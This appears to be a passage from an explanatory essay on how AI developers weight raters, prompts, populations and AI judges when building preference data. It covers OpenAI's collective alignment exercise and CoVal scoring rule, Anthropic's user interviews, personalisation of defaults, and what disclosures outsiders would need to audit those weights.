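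OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an earlier exercise for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time on average. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated process each turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The participants' role was advisory, because OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest.

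If OpenAI pooled all the rankings from this exercise, someone who reviewed 20 prompts counted four times as much as someone who reviewed five. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population. If the target were everyone in the world, equal weight per participant would make each US resident count about 12 times as much as each person elsewhere. An average agreement of 80 percent could also hide a dissatisfied minority. A tenth of participants might agree only half the time while the others agree 83 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample was small and limited to people who could read English, and that no single default would satisfy everyone.

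OpenAI published the CoVal dataset with an exact rule for combining people's judgments. The same group of participants rated six prepared criteria for each prompt and could add their own. For each criterion a response meets, it earns points equal to the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. Dividing the total by the highest achievable score and averaging over prompts gives each prompt equal weight.

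Only the person who wrote an added criterion rated it, so a rating of 10 gives it 10 points. A prepared criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average also gets 10 points, because the rule multiplies the average by the fourth root of the number of raters, which is 2. If one of those 16 people raises their rating by a point, the score rises by an eighth of a point, while the same change by the writer of an added criterion raises its score by a full point. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim that this is the best rule, but they published it along with the ratings, so others can replace the fourth root and see what changes. They also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

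Anthropic has consulted far more people, though from a different population. Its *Societal Impacts* page reports that nearly 81,000 Claude.ai users accepted an invitation to discuss how they use AI and their hopes and fears about it. A sample this large can reveal needs that a survey of 1,000 people would miss. But it excludes people who don't use Claude.ai, and those who accepted may differ from those who didn't.

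### AI judges

Conitzer and colleagues describe a method of AI feedback in which a developer gives a language model a prompt, two responses and some written principles, and asks it to choose between the responses. The developer then trains the reward model on the probabilities the language model assigns to the two responses.

With only one AI judge, equal weight per comparison and equal weight per rater are the same. But the judge may have learned from people's comparisons, which had weights of their own. OpenAI acknowledges that the model it used to apply the Model Spec had been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

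Suppose a developer trains a judge on the ten-rater data with a plain sum and a single shared score gap. The judge gives the direct response a 66.7 percent chance of being better, although only 40 percent of the raters prefer it. If the developer uses this judge to label a million new pairs, reweighting the new labels can't recover the 40 percent, because they contain no record of the original raters. If the judge outputs only the more likely answer for each pair, all one million labels favour the direct response.

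The written principles have weights too. In another step that Conitzer and colleagues describe, the developer repeatedly draws a principle from a list and has the model revise a response to follow it. If every entry on the list is equally likely to be drawn, a principle listed in three wordings is three times as likely to be drawn as one listed once. Coyne discusses letting a representative outside group write the principles, but the developer must then decide how to choose the group and combine its members' suggestions. Coyne also mentions a method in which a language model extracts principles from people's comparisons, so the principles depend on how much each person contributed.

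### Personalisation

Users don't need to outvote one another on tone if each can have the tone they like. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which users can't change, from defaults, which they can. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October update dropped most of the detailed style rules so that style can adapt to what people prefer. The model can use conversations and memories to infer those preferences, but it should stay objective unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and shouldn't guess which one the user wants to hear.

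Defaults still matter because many people never change them. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer direct responses and 40 percent prefer cautious ones, and a quarter of the people who dislike the default change it. A direct default then leaves 70 percent of users with the style they prefer, compared with 55 percent for a cautious default. Inferring preferences automatically would help more people, but a new user has no history to learn from.

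Personalisation also can't settle disputes about answers that affect other people. The manager who wants to avoid hiring women could ask for an assistant that never objects, but that preference shouldn't decide the matter. For hard rules and answers that affect others, the developer still has to decide whose preferences count.

### What outsiders would need to check the weights

OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The document describes intended behaviour but leaves out most details of the training used to produce it. Outsiders would need a separate disclosure to check how a developer weighted its data.

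The developer should disclose how many raters it used and how many comparisons each one made. A chart without names would be enough to show whether a few people supplied most of the data. The developer should also describe any caps or minimums, how it paid raters, and whether a contractor's rulebook guided their answers.

Outsiders need to know the share of prompts by topic and language, where the prompts came from, how the developer removed duplicates, and how it weighted prompts by use or stakes, if at all. They need this information separately for the reward model and for reinforcement learning, because the two stages can use different mixes of prompts.

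The developer should name its target population, give its source for each group's share of that population, and list how many raters and comparisons came from each group. It could combine very small groups to protect privacy. If an AI judge supplied the comparisons, the developer should report the same information for the human data that trained the judge, and say who wrote and approved the judge's principles.

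With the raw records, the developer can recompute the results under each unit. Training a full assistant several times would be expensive, but the developer could retrain only the reward model and report the score gaps for a fixed list of contested traits, such as directness, caution and warmth. It would disclose the results for all four units side by side, along with the nested result for each plausible population and mix of prompts. An independent auditor could repeat the calculations without publishing the raw records.

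Agreement between the units is reassuring only if raters had real alternatives. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that, on average, only 15 percent of sets of four responses from one model included a response with traditional values. When they asked a model to write four responses with diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent. Without such variety, the results may look the same under every unit even though many raters would have preferred something else. The disclosure should therefore explain how the developer generated the responses and include enough examples to show outsiders what choices raters had.
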